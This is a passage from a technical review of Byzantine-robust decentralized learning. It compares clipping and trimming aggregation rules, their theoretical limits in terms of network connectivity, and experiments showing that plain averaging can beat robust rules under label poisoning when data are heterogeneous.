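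A fixed radius has the advantage that honest agents' effects on each other cancel out in the average if their weights are symmetric. If the two agents at the ends of the dumbbell's link hold 0 and 10 and both use a radius of 1, each moves the same distance towards the other and their mean remains 5. If their radii are 1 and 3, the second agent moves three times as far as the first and the mean falls. Adaptive radii can differ between agents in this way, so they can distort the shared model even when no agent is corrupted.

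This also limits what the experiment without corrupted agents can show. With a large enough radius, ClippedGossip is plain averaging, which is the best rule on an honest dumbbell. If the two groups are a distance of 10 apart, a radius of 1 would reduce the exchange between them to a tenth. Since ClippedGossip learned about as fast as plain averaging, clipping probably had little effect in that run. The run doesn't test the more important question of whether the same radius also protects the agents when some of them are corrupted.

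He and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They used a smaller dumbbell with five honest agents and one corrupted agent in each group, and tried radii from 0.1 to 10 against three attacks. Accuracy was similar at every radius, and the adaptive rule also did well. This is reassuring, but it may also mean that the attacks were weak.

They then tested two networks with larger gaps, again with different data at each agent. One was a "small-world" network with ten honest agents and a gap of 0.084, a ring in which a few links lead to random agents instead of near neighbours. The other was a torus, a three-by-three grid that wraps around at the edges, with a gap of 0.131. Each also had two corrupted agents. ClippedGossip did best under all the attacks, followed by the geometric median. The theorem cannot explain these good results, because the condition δ < γ²/32 would allow a corrupted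 weight of less than 0.06% in these networks.

In another test, one agent in a ring had two honest neighbours and three corrupted ones. ClippedGossip with a radius of 0.1 still worked, while the trimmed mean and the geometric median failed. But with such a small radius the agents were close to training alone, which can work well on MNIST when all agents draw data from the same distribution, as they did here.

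He and colleagues also designed an attack, "dissensus", that targets sparse networks. A corrupted agent calculates how far a neighbour's honest neighbours would pull that neighbour's model, then sends a model that pulls it at least as far in the opposite direction. On a dumbbell network, ClippedGossip's accuracy fell sharply as the number of attackers grew. With many attackers, the average of all honest models was worse than the average of either group's models. The same had happened with the older rules when there was no attacker.

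*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* gives a radius that an agent can calculate. If an agent has at most N corrupted neighbours, it lowers the radius until it has clipped 2N messages. For N = 1, the radius is the second-largest distance, which is 1 in the example with P, Q and R. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* proves that the honest agents reach agreement if the corrupted neighbours are few enough relative to the gap, although the value they agree on may be biased. The theorem covers averaging but not training.

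### Removing before clipping

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) also replaces the radius with one based on what an agent can observe, and proves a result for training. The agent needs only an upper limit on δ. It removes the most distant models one at a time while their total weight stays within that limit, and gives their weight to its own model. It then clips the rest using the formula √(D/δ), where it calculates D from the remaining neighbours and sets δ to the limit.

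In the earlier example with a limit of 1/4, the agent removes R. The radius is 1.12, so P and Q are unchanged, and the new model is (0.875, 2.25). A corrupted R would not affect this result, whereas under ClippedGossip it could still move the agent by 0.25.

The guarantee for a single round is weaker than ClippedGossip's with its ideal radius. The squared error is at most 10δ times the largest squared distance to an honest neighbour, while for ClippedGossip it is at most 4δ times a weighted average of those squared distances. The error floor after training is again of order δζ²/γ², but Yang and Ghaderi define ζ by the largest difference between an honest gradient and the average, not by the mean difference. They too require δ to be at most a small multiple of γ².

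The tests used random networks of 30 agents, in which each pair had a link with probability 0.5. The agents held different MNIST digits, and 5 or 10 of the agents were corrupted. The corrupted agents used dissensus and two other attacks. Inner product manipulation pushes an agent away from its honest neighbours, and "a little is enough" shifts the average of the honest models by an amount small enough to pass as normal variation. The table gives the rule's gain in accuracy over ClippedGossip, in percentage points.

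| Model and corrupted agents | Inner product manipulation | A little is enough | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Neural network, 5 | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Neural network, 10 | 26 | 4 | 35 |

These are large gains, especially with ten corrupted agents. But Yang and Ghaderi do not state which radius they gave ClippedGossip, and its performance under attack may depend on that choice. Their networks were dense, with about 15 neighbours per agent, so an honest agent could lose several messages and still learn from the others.

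On the dumbbell, the removal step would probably bring back the original problem. The agent at the end of the connecting link gives the other group's model a weight of 1/11. If the limit on δ is at least 1/11 (about 9.1%), the agent first removes its most distant model, the only one with information about the other five digits. The theorem does not rule this out, because the dumbbell's small gap permits only a much lower limit. Yang and Ghaderi tested neither a dumbbell nor a network without corrupted agents.

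They suggest that agents that don't know δ start with a low limit and raise it if accuracy is poor. That works only if agents can recognise poor accuracy, but an agent that tests its model on its own images of 0 to 4 would not notice that it had never learned 5 to 9.

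## How many corrupted neighbours a network can tolerate

On the dumbbell, the theorem for ClippedGossip does not allow even one corrupted neighbour. Gaucher and colleagues proved that a much milder condition is enough for a family of rules they call robust gossip. The condition limits the weight of the corrupted neighbours relative to λ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest agents' network. They also proved that no condition based on these two quantities can allow more than twice as much corrupted weight.

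### Adding up differences

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum turn the models in a neighbourhood directly into a new model. In robust gossip, an agent first subtracts its own model from each neighbour's. It then adds up the differences with a robust rule and moves by a fraction of the result:

new xₖ = xₖ + η · F(xₗ − xₖ, over all neighbours l)

Here xₖ is agent k's model after its gradient step, and η is a number called the communication step. F is a robust version of a weighted sum, in which each link has the same weight at both ends. If F is replaced by the plain weighted sum, the update becomes ordinary gossip averaging. ClippedGossip also belongs to the family.

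The change matters when agents have different data. In a plain sum of differences, each link moves its two agents by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the mean of all models stays the same. Averaging the models separately at each agent can change the mean. For example, three honest agents in a chain hold 0, 0 and 6, with a mean of 2. If each takes the equal average of its neighbourhood, they get 0, 2 and 3, and the mean falls to 1.67. With summed differences and η = 1/3, they get 0, 2 and 4, which keeps the mean at 2. A robust F can shift the mean somewhat, but the error depends on how far an agent's model is from those of its honest neighbours, and shrinks as the models get closer.

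Combining models directly can also keep groups from ever agreeing, as trimming did with the two groups of three. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) shows that the median can fail in the same way even when each of the six agents is linked to all but one of the others, because three of the five models in its neighbourhood, including its own, hold its group's value.

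### The two limits

Let b be the largest total weight of corrupted neighbours at any honest agent. If every link has weight one, b is simply the largest number of corrupted neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues call an algorithm robust if it always brings the honest models closer, in mean squared distance, to the average they started from. They prove two limits:

- If 2b ≥ λ₂, no algorithm can guarantee this on the basis of b and λ₂ alone.
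- If 4b < λ₂, a practical clipping rule named CS+ guarantees it.

The limits are easiest to interpret in a complete network, where all agents are linked to one another. Suppose it has H honest agents and f corrupted ones, and every link has weight one. Then b = f. The honest agents' Laplacian matrix has H − 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. If we multiply it by a list of values that add up to zero, an agent with value x gets (H − 1)·x minus the sum of the other values. That sum is −x, so the result is H·x. Every eigenvalue except the first is therefore H, so λ₂ = H. The first limit requires 2f < H, so fewer than one third of all agents may be corrupted. CS+ requires 4f < H, so fewer than one fifth may be corrupted.

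Wu and colleagues had earlier proposed iterative outlier scissor (IOS), a rule for sparse networks. An agent computes the weighted average of its neighbourhood, discards the model farthest from that average (but never its own), and repeats this until it has discarded as many models as it expects to be corrupted. It then averages the rest. The agents choose symmetric weights beforehand so that they all have equal influence. IOS did better than the median, the geometric median and Krum in a test with ten honest and two corrupted agents, but its guarantee weakens as the network grows. Gaucher and colleagues calculate that in a complete network with H honest agents, the guarantee holds up to a corrupted share of about 1/(9√H), which is 1.1% for 100 honest agents and 0.11% for 10,000.

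The table compares these guarantees, along with one for nearest-neighbour averaging, in which an agent ignores the models farthest from its own.

| Rule | Condition | Corrupted share in a complete network | Corrupted agents allowed with 100 honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2b < λ₂ | below 1/3 | 49 |
| CS+ | 4b < λ₂ | below 1/5 | 24 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 8b < λ₂ | below 1/9 | 12 |
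| IOS | 8b·√H ≤ λ₂ | about 1/(9√H) | 1 |

In sparse networks, the guarantee for CS+ requires more links than trimming does. For b = 1, λ₂ must be above 4, which is possible only if every honest agent has at least four honest neighbours. Including the corrupted one, each agent then needs at least five neighbours, whereas trimming can work with three. The guarantee also depends on how the links are arranged. Each agent on the dumbbell has at least nine honest neighbours, but λ₂ is only about 0.17, so even one corrupted neighbour exceeds the first limit.

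Random links are much more effective. In a large random network where every agent has d honest neighbours, λ₂ is close to d − 2√(d − 1), however many agents there are. With 11 honest neighbours each, λ₂ is about 4.7, which is enough for CS+ to withstand one corrupted neighbour per agent. The network can then grow without each agent needing more links.

### Why no rule can pass the first limit

The proof uses three groups of m agents. Every agent is linked to all the others in its group and to k agents in each of the other two groups. One whole group is corrupted, but the honest agents don't know which.

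Suppose the agents in the first group all hold 0. They receive 0 from the second group and 10 from the third. If the third group is corrupted, all honest agents already hold the right average, 0, and a robust algorithm must leave them there. If the second group is corrupted instead, the right average is 5, but the first group receives the same messages as before, so it still has to stay at 0.

Now suppose the first two groups are honest and hold the values 0 and 10. The third group can send 0 to the first and 10 to the second, so that each sees one group that agrees with it and one that doesn't. By the same argument, neither may change its value, so the honest agents never get closer to their average of 5.

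Each honest agent in this network has k corrupted neighbours, so b = k. We can find λ₂ by giving every agent in one honest group the value 1 and every agent in the other the value −1. Each agent then differs by 2 from k of its honest neighbours and matches the rest, so the Laplacian multiplies its value by 2k. Gaucher and colleagues show that this is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, so λ₂ = 2k = 2b, exactly at the limit. Unlike He and colleagues' proof with an invented group, this proof needs a third of the agents to be corrupted, but each honest agent can have very few corrupted neighbours. With k = 1 and groups of 1,000, no algorithm works even though each honest agent has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one corrupted neighbour.

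The result means that λ₂ and b alone cannot distinguish the networks with 2b ≥ λ₂ that fail from those that don't. A more detailed measure of the network might do better.

The limits also depend on whether the honest agents only need to agree or need to agree on a value near their average. Suppose 50 agents form a long strip in which the first five are all linked to each other and each later agent is linked to the three before it. With one corrupted agent, LeBlanc and colleagues' theorem guarantees that trimming brings the honest agents to a common value, although λ₂ is only about 0.06. However, that value may be further from the average than most of their starting values were.

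For models with many parameters, keeping the result within the honest range requires a very large number of agents. The range naturally extends to the set of all weighted averages of the honest models. Gaucher and colleagues cite a result by Vaidya that agents who repeatedly exchange models with d parameters can stay within this set and reach agreement only if there are at least (d + 2)·f + 1 of them. For a million parameters and one corrupted agent (f = 1), that is more than a million agents. Robust gossip avoids this requirement because it is designed only to reduce the mean squared distance from the average.

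### CS+ and nearest-neighbour averaging in one neighbourhood

CS+ sets its clipping threshold the same way as the rule in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*. If all links have weight one, the threshold is the distance to the 2b-th farthest neighbour. With other weights, it is the largest distance for which the neighbours at least that far away have a total weight of at least 2b.

*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduced nearest-neighbour averaging for complete networks. Each agent drops the f models farthest from its own and averages the rest, including its own. This is the same as adding the remaining differences, scaled by η = 1/H, to the agent's own model, so it is also a form of robust gossip.

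Suppose five honest agents and one corrupted agent are all linked to one another, so b = 1 and η = 1/5. One honest agent holds 10, and its honest neighbours hold 8, 11, 13 and 16. The average of the five honest values is 11.6.

| Value from the corrupted neighbour | Plain sum | CS+ | Nearest-neighbour averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| 4.1 | 10.42 | 10.4 | 9.22 |

When the corrupted value is 40, the second-largest distance is 6. CS+ shortens the difference of 30 to 6, so the differences −2, 1, 3, 6 and 6 add up to 14. A fifth of this is 2.8, so the agent moves to 12.8. Nearest-neighbour averaging drops the corrupted value and gives exactly the average of the honest values.

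A corrupted value of 4.1 is slightly closer to the agent's value than the honest 16 is, so nearest-neighbour averaging now drops the 16 and keeps the 4.1. It loses an honest difference of 6 and gains a false one of −5.9, giving an error of 2.38. CS+ shortens the honest difference only from 6 to 5.9, and its error is still 1.2. Dropping values is therefore better against obvious errors, but its worst-case error in this neighbourhood is about twice as large.

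The threshold of 2b also explains the condition for CS+. Corrupted neighbours have a total weight of at most b, so honest neighbours with a weight of at least b are at or beyond the threshold τ. Shortening their differences causes an error of at most their weighted distances minus b·τ. The corrupted neighbours add at most b·τ, which cancels the last term. The total error is thus no larger than the sum of the weighted distances of these honest neighbours. Their weight is at most 2b, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

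(error of F)² ≤ 2b · (weighted sum of squared distances to all honest neighbours)

In general, if the factor on the right is ρ·b, robust gossip works when 2ρb < λ₂. CS+ has ρ = 2, while nearest-neighbour averaging and ClippedGossip with its ideal radius both have ρ = 4. That radius requires an agent to know which neighbours are honest. With the same knowledge, the agent could choose a better radius that gives ρ = 1 and reaches the first limit. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether any practical rule can reach it.

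Agents using CS+ still need to know an upper limit on b. The communication step must also be no larger than one over the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue, which depends on the whole network. Agents can avoid computing this eigenvalue by using Metropolis weights, for which a step of 1/2 is always small enough. If they don't wait for slow messages, and messages with a total weight of up to b may be missing, the proven condition for CS+ tightens to 8b < λ₂.

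### Agreement at the price of bias

In each round, averaging reduces the disagreement among honest agents, but it also lets corrupted neighbours shift their mean. Let V be the mean squared distance of the honest models from their mean. After one round of CS+,

- the mean squared distance from the old mean is at most [1 − η·(λ₂ − 4b)] · V
- the squared shift of the mean is at most 4bη · V.

A larger communication step speeds up agreement but also allows a larger shift. In a complete network with 100 honest agents and η = 1/100, both bounds are 8% of V with two corrupted agents and 40% with ten.

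If the agents repeat the averaging without taking gradient steps, their disagreement goes to zero but the shifts add up. The bound on the total squared shift is about 0.16·V with two corrupted agents, stays below V with up to six, and is about 3·V with ten. With 7 to 24 corrupted agents, the honest ones are certain to agree on a value, but the theorem no longer guarantees that this value is closer to the right average than their starting models were.

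### What more training cannot remove

For learning, Gaucher and colleagues combine robust gossip with gradient steps and momentum. Their guarantee covers non-convex losses with gradients that change at a limited rate. Let s = 4b/λ₂, so that s reaches 1 at the limit for CS+, and let γ be λ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the agents take enough averaging rounds between gradient steps, about 1/(γ(1 − s)) times a logarithmic factor, the squared gradient of the average honest loss falls to the order of

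s·ζ² / (γ·(1 − s)²)

As with ClippedGossip, ζ² measures heterogeneity, and more training does not lower the floor. In the complete network with 100 honest agents, the floor is about 12 times as high with ten corrupted agents as with two.

With only one averaging round per gradient step, the bound is of order ζ²/(γ²(1 − s)²) on a sparse network. This is clearly too pessimistic when few agents are corrupted, because it leaves an error even at b = 0, where ordinary diffusion with a shrinking step size has none. Even the better bound improves little on ClippedGossip's. With weights such as Metropolis weights, s is roughly b/γ up to a constant factor, so when corruption is well below the limit, the error floor is again of order bζ²/γ². The theorem's main gain is that it allows far more corruption.

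Some error is unavoidable. Suppose up to 10 of 100 agents may be corrupted, and each agent's loss is half the squared distance between its model and its measurement. Ninety agents behave as if they had measured 0, and ten as if they had measured 10. If those ten are corrupted, the best model for the honest agents is 0. If ten of the other 90 are corrupted instead, the best model is 100/90, or about 1.11. The messages are the same in both cases, so any algorithm is wrong by at least 0.56 in one of them. Doubling the outlying measurement to 20 would double this minimum error.

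Farhadkhani and colleagues cite the general result that, with f corrupted agents among K, no algorithm can guarantee an error floor below the order of (f/K)·ζ². They prove that nearest-neighbour averaging with momentum achieves a floor of this order in a complete network if at most one agent in 11 is corrupted. To reach a comparable error, each honest agent must compute up to 1 + f times as many gradients as it would with no corruption. If agents average about log K times per gradient step, the method tolerates corruption of almost one fifth of them, but it needs even more gradients.

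The most precise results so far are for networks with a central server. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, describe a robust rule by a number κ, where the rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest messages. No rule can have a κ below f/(K − 2f), which is 0.44 for four corrupted agents among 17. They also let heterogeneity grow with the gradient, so that its mean square is at most ζ² + β² times the squared average gradient. The floor is then of order

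κ·ζ² / (1 − κ·β²)

and they prove a matching lower bound. Without momentum, noise in the gradients adds a similar term, with the noise variance in place of ζ². Momentum removes that term but not the one from heterogeneity. The lower bound relies on a rule built to make the largest error its κ allows in every round, so a particular rule may do better.

Ruan and colleagues also trained MNIST classifiers on 17 honest agents with several robust rules. When the agents had similar data but computed each gradient from one image, momentum brought the robust rules' accuracy close to that of plain averaging. When the agents had very different data and used 64 images per gradient, the robust rules remained less accurate than plain averaging, with or without momentum.

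### Errors on new data

The floors above concern the loss that agents minimise. A model trained on a fixed set of examples can also do worse on new data than on those examples, and this difference is its generalisation error. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) bounds this error for strongly convex losses. With H honest agents holding Z examples each and no corrupted agents, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(H·Z), apart from logarithms. Corrupted agents add a term that does not depend on Z. This term is proportional to the sum of the gradient noise variance and ζ², and it grows as the robust rule departs further from an equal average of the honest models. Ye and colleagues compare corrupted messages to false training examples, which extra honest examples don't remove.

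An agent that trains alone avoids this term, but its other errors shrink only as 1/Z. It also has a permanent error if its data differ from the other agents'. Ye and colleagues conclude that cooperation is worthwhile when agents have few examples and very different data. If agents have plenty of examples from the same distribution, training alone may be safer. In an MNIST test with eight honest and two corrupted agents and very uneven data, an agent that trained alone had a much larger generalisation error than the agents that cooperated.

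The theory assumes that the best shared model has an expected loss of zero. If losses can't be negative, that model must also be the best one for every honest agent, so the result doesn't cover agents whose data require different models. The algorithm's lack of momentum may also make the bound's noise term larger than necessary.

Agents can also add noise to protect their privacy. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that adding more of this noise increases the generalisation error when there is little of it, but reduces the error when there is already a lot.

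### Experiments

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour averaging in complete networks, with 5 of 26 agents corrupted on MNIST and 3 of 16 on CIFAR-10. They ran every experiment five times under four attacks. On CIFAR-10, their method was almost as accurate as plain averaging with no corrupted agents. ClippedGossip did about as well as their method when the corrupted agents trained on false labels, but fell to about 10% accuracy under two of the other attacks, no better than guessing among ten classes. BRIDGE ended at around 10% under all four attacks.

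These tests fall outside the conditions the theorem covers, because nearly one fifth of the agents were corrupted and the agents averaged only once per gradient step. The tests also compare more than the combination rules, since nearest-neighbour averaging used a momentum coefficient of 0.99, ClippedGossip used 0.9, and BRIDGE used no momentum.

Gaucher and colleagues gave every rule the same momentum and tested sparser networks. On MNIST, they used 26 honest agents in two fully linked groups of 13, with each agent also linked to eight in the other group, which gives λ₂ = 16. They varied the number of corrupted neighbours per honest agent from 1 to 11 and trained for 300 rounds on unevenly distributed data. In theory, CS+ is guaranteed to be robust to up to three corrupted neighbours, and the sparse-network version of nearest-neighbour averaging to one. The condition for IOS is not met with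 even one corrupted neighbour, and with eight or more, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on λ₂ and b.

The corrupted messages were tailored to each rule and each honest agent. This makes the test fairer for rules that drop models, because such rules completely remove a crude attack like the value of 40 in the example. Gaucher and colleagues also designed a new attack that drives apart the most weakly connected parts of the honest network. It damaged nearest-neighbour averaging, ClippedGossip and IOS more than the older attacks, while CS+ remained highly resilient. Nearest-neighbour averaging failed before the theoretical limit, and the rules broke down in the order the theory predicted.

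The CIFAR-10 experiment used 16 honest agents in two groups of eight, trained for 5,000 rounds with λ₂ = 12. Some attacks that raised the training loss had less effect on test accuracy, so the two measures do not always rank the rules in the same way. The paper gives the number of corrupted neighbours as three in one place and one in another, but the guarantee for CS+ covers only one or two in this setup. Each training experiment was run only once, so small differences between the rules could be due to chance.

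## Poisoned labels: a case in which averaging does better

The attackers in these tests could send any model. A poisoned agent is a milder threat because only its training labels are wrong. In January 2026, Peng and colleagues compared weighted averaging with robust rules against such an agent and found that averaging can be more accurate when the honest agents have very different data.

### Ten agents, one with false labels

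The main experiments have nine honest agents and one poisoned agent. On MNIST, the poisoned agent replaces each digit b with 9 − b, so it labels a 3 as a 6. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reverses the class labels in the same way. The agents train a linear classifier (softmax regression) on MNIST and a convolutional neural network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100. They do so on three networks:

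- In the two-castle network, the agents form two groups of five. Each has links to everyone in its own group and to all but one agent in the other, so its neighbourhood has nine members. The global contamination rate is 1/10 and the local rate is 1/9.
- In the line network, the poisoned agent sits between honest ones. Without it, the honest agents fall into two separate groups.
- In the fan network, the nine honest agents form a line and the poisoned agent has a link to every one of them. An honest agent at the end of the line has only three models in its neighbourhood, one of them poisoned, so the local rate is 1/3.

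Peng and colleagues also divide the data in three ways. They shuffle it evenly across the agents, give each agent a somewhat different mix of classes, or give each class to only one agent. In the last case, each agent has one digit on MNIST or ten classes on CIFAR-100.

Averaging uses Metropolis weights. The robust rules include the trimmed mean, the geometric median, IOS and ClippedGossip. FABA is an older rule similar to IOS, but it uses plain averages instead of weighted ones. Centred clipping works here much like ClippedGossip, but gives every neighbour equal weight. LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, sorts gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

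Peng and colleagues plot the accuracies and describe how the rules rank. Their baseline is averaging with no false labels.

| Network | Shuffled data | Mildly different data | Separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All rules close to the baseline | FABA and IOS best | Most rules lose accuracy; averaging among the best |
| Line | All rules close to the baseline | All rules lose accuracy | Averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, geometric median and LFighter drop sharply |
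| Fan | Robust rules such as IOS ahead of averaging | Robust rules begin to lose accuracy | Averaging best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS drop sharply |

Centred clipping and ClippedGossip do not show the sharp drops seen with some other rules. This fits the dumbbell result, where clipping let some information through a link that other rules blocked. However, both still did worse than averaging in a preliminary MNIST test on the fan network.

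A larger model, ResNet34, trained on Tiny-ImageNet photographs, gave a similar result on the two-castle network. Averaging did worse than the robust rules on shuffled and mildly different data. With separate classes it came second, slightly behind the geometric median. Averaging stayed in the top three when Peng and colleagues raised the number of poisoned agents to three, or the total number of agents to 30.

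The accuracies are for the average of all honest models, which may differ from any individual agent's model. If the models in the two halves of the line diverge, their average can be less accurate than the model in either half, as He and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Some of the sharp drops in accuracy for ResNet18 may therefore come from measuring the averaged model.

### How much harm a false label can do

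In softmax regression, the model gives each class a probability. For one image, the gradient of the weights for class k is

(probability of class k − 1) · image, if the label is k

(probability of class k) · image, otherwise

For each class, the factor in front of the image lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of these factors add up to at most 2. The whole gradient is therefore at most twice as long as the image, whatever the label, though a false label can still turn it in a harmful direction.

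Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned agent's gradient and the average honest gradient. If g is the average honest gradient, h is the average poisoned gradient and δ is the global contamination rate, then the average over the whole network is

(1 − δ)·g + δ·h = g + δ·(h − g)

Averaging with symmetric weights does not change the mean of all the models, so only this combined gradient moves it. Once the agents agree, training stops where the combined gradient is zero, and at that point g has length at most δA. This bound does not depend on the network's layout, as long as the whole network is connected.

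A line of five agents shows how this can favour averaging. Each agent's model is a single number, and its loss is half the squared distance between that number and the agent's measurement. The honest agents have measured 0, 0, 10 and 10, with a mean of 5. The poisoned agent sits between the 0s and the 10s and has a false measurement of 20.

With averaging and a small step size, all five models settle near 8, which is 3 away from the right answer. With a trimmed mean that guards against one corrupted neighbour, every message is discarded because no agent has enough neighbours. The honest agents therefore end up at 0, 0, 10 and 10, each 5 away from the right answer.

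In this example, δ is 1/5 and A is 15, so δA equals averaging's error of 3. Trimming's error of 5 equals the heterogeneity ζ, measured here as the largest difference between an honest agent's gradient and the honest average. Averaging has the smaller error as long as the false measurement lies between −20 and 30. If the false measurement were 50, averaging's error would be 9.

The example also shows a limit of the result, because a measurement, unlike a digit label, can be any number. In regression with a squared loss, one false label can make the gradient as large as the attacker wants. The argument for averaging works best in classification, where labels come from a fixed list.

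The poisoned agent in the middle also helps the others, because it averages honestly and so passes information from the 0s to the 10s. It speeds up agreement on the fan network, where the spectral gap with Metropolis weights is about 0.13 for all ten agents but only 0.04 for the nine honest agents alone. Metropolis weights depend on how many links an agent has, so averaging gives this hub a weight of only 1/10 in every neighbourhood, whereas a rule that counts messages treats it as one model in three or four.

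### Why robust rules discard rare classes

When each class is held by only one agent, robust rules also tend to discard honest messages. Suppose ten agents start with all weights at zero, so the model gives every digit a probability of 1/10, and only one agent has images of the digit 7. In the first gradient step, that agent raises the weights for 7 in proportion to 0.9 times its average image. The honest agents with other digits lower the same weights in proportion to 0.1 times their own average images.

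For pixels that are often dark in a 7, the largest value therefore comes from the only agent with examples of that digit, and a trimmed mean drops it. The same happens with the other digits. The model can still learn something, because the gradients change during training, but trimming discards much of the information it needs, while averaging keeps all of it.

Dividing the data by class also makes the test easy for averaging. Suppose the poisoned agent has all the 3s and labels them as 6s. No honest agent has a 3, so the false labels don't conflict with any honest agent's data. A flexible enough model can learn to label every 3 as a 6 and still recognise the nine honest agents' digits. It gets the 3s in the test set wrong, but so would a model trained only on the honest agents' data. If honest agents also had 3s, the training data would contain both correct and false labels for that digit.

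### Local and global contamination

For very different data, Peng and colleagues assume that A is of the same order as ζ. They then compare two error floors, measured by the squared gradient of the average honest loss:

- δ²·ζ² for averaging, where δ is the global contamination rate
- δ_loc²·ζ² for the best majority-following robust rule, where δ_loc is the local rate.

A majority-following rule returns the honest model whenever all honest models in a neighbourhood are identical and outnumber the poisoned ones. The trimmed mean, FABA and IOS are majority-following. This comparison excludes centred clipping and ClippedGossip because a poisoned model always shifts their output a little.

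On the two-castle network, the ratio of the floors is

(1/9)² ÷ (1/10)² = 100/81 ≈ 1.23

The bound for the robust rule is thus about 23% higher than the bound for averaging. Averaging's advantage shrinks as the network grows, since each agent has links to all but one of the others. With one poisoned agent among 30, the ratio of the bounds is only 1.07, so the larger networks are a weaker test of the theory. The ratio can be very large in a sparse network. If one of 1,000 agents is poisoned and every neighbourhood has ten members, the global rate is 0.1%, the local rate is 10%, and the ratio of the bounds is 10,000.

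The assumption about A and ζ has some support. When each agent has data for only one digit, the proofs for softmax regression allow A to be up to about eight times ζ. Peng and colleagues measured both during training on the two-castle network and found them to be of the same order of magnitude. With shuffled data, ζ was smaller, and robust rules had less information from honest agents to lose.

On the fan network, the same formula would give a ratio of about 11, but the upper bound for robust rules does not apply there. Its proof requires each honest agent's weights to be close to the agents' long-run influence. More exactly, the absolute differences between the two must add up to less than 1. The agent at the end of the honest line might give itself a weight of 2/3 and its neighbour 1/3, while every honest agent has a long-run influence of 1/9. The differences add up to

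5/9 + 2/9 + 7/9 = 14/9

which is too large. Without a bound, nobody can say how badly a robust rule might do, but failure does not follow. Nine honest agents in a line would fail the same condition with no poisoned agent present, and plain averaging would still bring them to agreement. On the line network, the problem is more fundamental, because the two honest groups can exchange information only through the poisoned agent.

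The comparison on the two-castle network is also less conclusive than the ratio suggests, because the floors leave out constants. In the proofs, the error under averaging is at most 4δ²A², while the error of a majority-following rule can be at least δ_loc²·ζ²/8 if A is no smaller than ζ. These constants differ by a factor of 32, far more than the ratio of 1.23.

The lower bound for robust rules comes from other networks. One has four honest agents, all linked to one another, and four poisoned agents. Each honest agent has two poisoned neighbours. In one version of the problem, all honest agents have label 1 and all poisoned agents have label 2. In the other version, two honest agents have label 2 and everyone else has label 1. Every neighbourhood contains the same collection of models in both versions, so a majority-following rule reaches the same result in both, although the right answers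 differ.

In that example, the local rate is 1/3 and the global rate is 1/2. The honest agents in all of the proof's networks are linked to one another, so the local rate never exceeds the global rate. The theorem therefore does not prove that averaging does better on a network where the global rate is lower than the local rate. The experiments and the line example are better evidence for that.

"Topology-independent" also describes only the floor that remains after long training, and the time needed to reach it still depends on the spectral gap. On a ring of 100 agents with weights of one third, the theorem applies only after about 14 million rounds, if the gradient changes no faster than the model. The theorem also assumes that agents compute exact gradients from all their data, while the neural networks in the experiments trained on batches of 32 images.

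### The same comparison with a server

The group first studied the question with a central server, in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). In that setting, the server averages the agents' momentum-smoothed gradients. Since the server receives every message, the local and global rates are the same. They prove that no algorithm that treats agents alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ²·ζ² when A is at least ζ. Averaging achieves this order when A is also of the same order as ζ.

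Ignoring constants, the bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², and the bound for FABA by 1/(1 − 3δ)². With 10% of agents poisoned, these factors are 1.6 and 2.0. With 30%, they are 6.3 and 100. The decentralised study also accounts for the network, which can make the local poisoning rate much higher than the global one.

The server study also lists accuracies for ten agents that trained a small neural network on MNIST. One agent flipped either none or all of its labels. A parameter β controls how evenly the digits are spread, and smaller values make the data more uneven.

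| Data | Flipped labels | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even (β = 5) | None | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Nearly even (β = 5) | All | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Uneven (β = 0.1) | None | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Uneven (β = 0.1) | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Very uneven (β = 0.01) | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
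| Very uneven (β = 0.01) | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

With very uneven data, averaging beat every robust rule, but most of its lead was there before anyone flipped a label. It was 7.8 percentage points more accurate than FABA without false labels and 7.7 points more accurate with them. Flipping the labels lowered the accuracy of both rules by about 9.5 points, roughly the share of one digit in the test set. Averaging did better because it kept honest messages that FABA discarded, not because it resisted the false labels better.

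At β = 0.1, averaging lost almost 11 points when the poisoned agent flipped all its labels, while FABA and LFighter lost nothing. The honest agents probably had enough correct examples of the affected digits for their models to learn them even when the rule ignored the poisoned agent. When the poisoned agent flipped only 40% of its labels, averaging was again the best rule, at 94.2%.

Averaging can also do badly when all agents have similar data. In the server study, averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for softmax regression trained on shuffled MNIST data. This agrees with the results of the MNIST test by Yin and colleagues.

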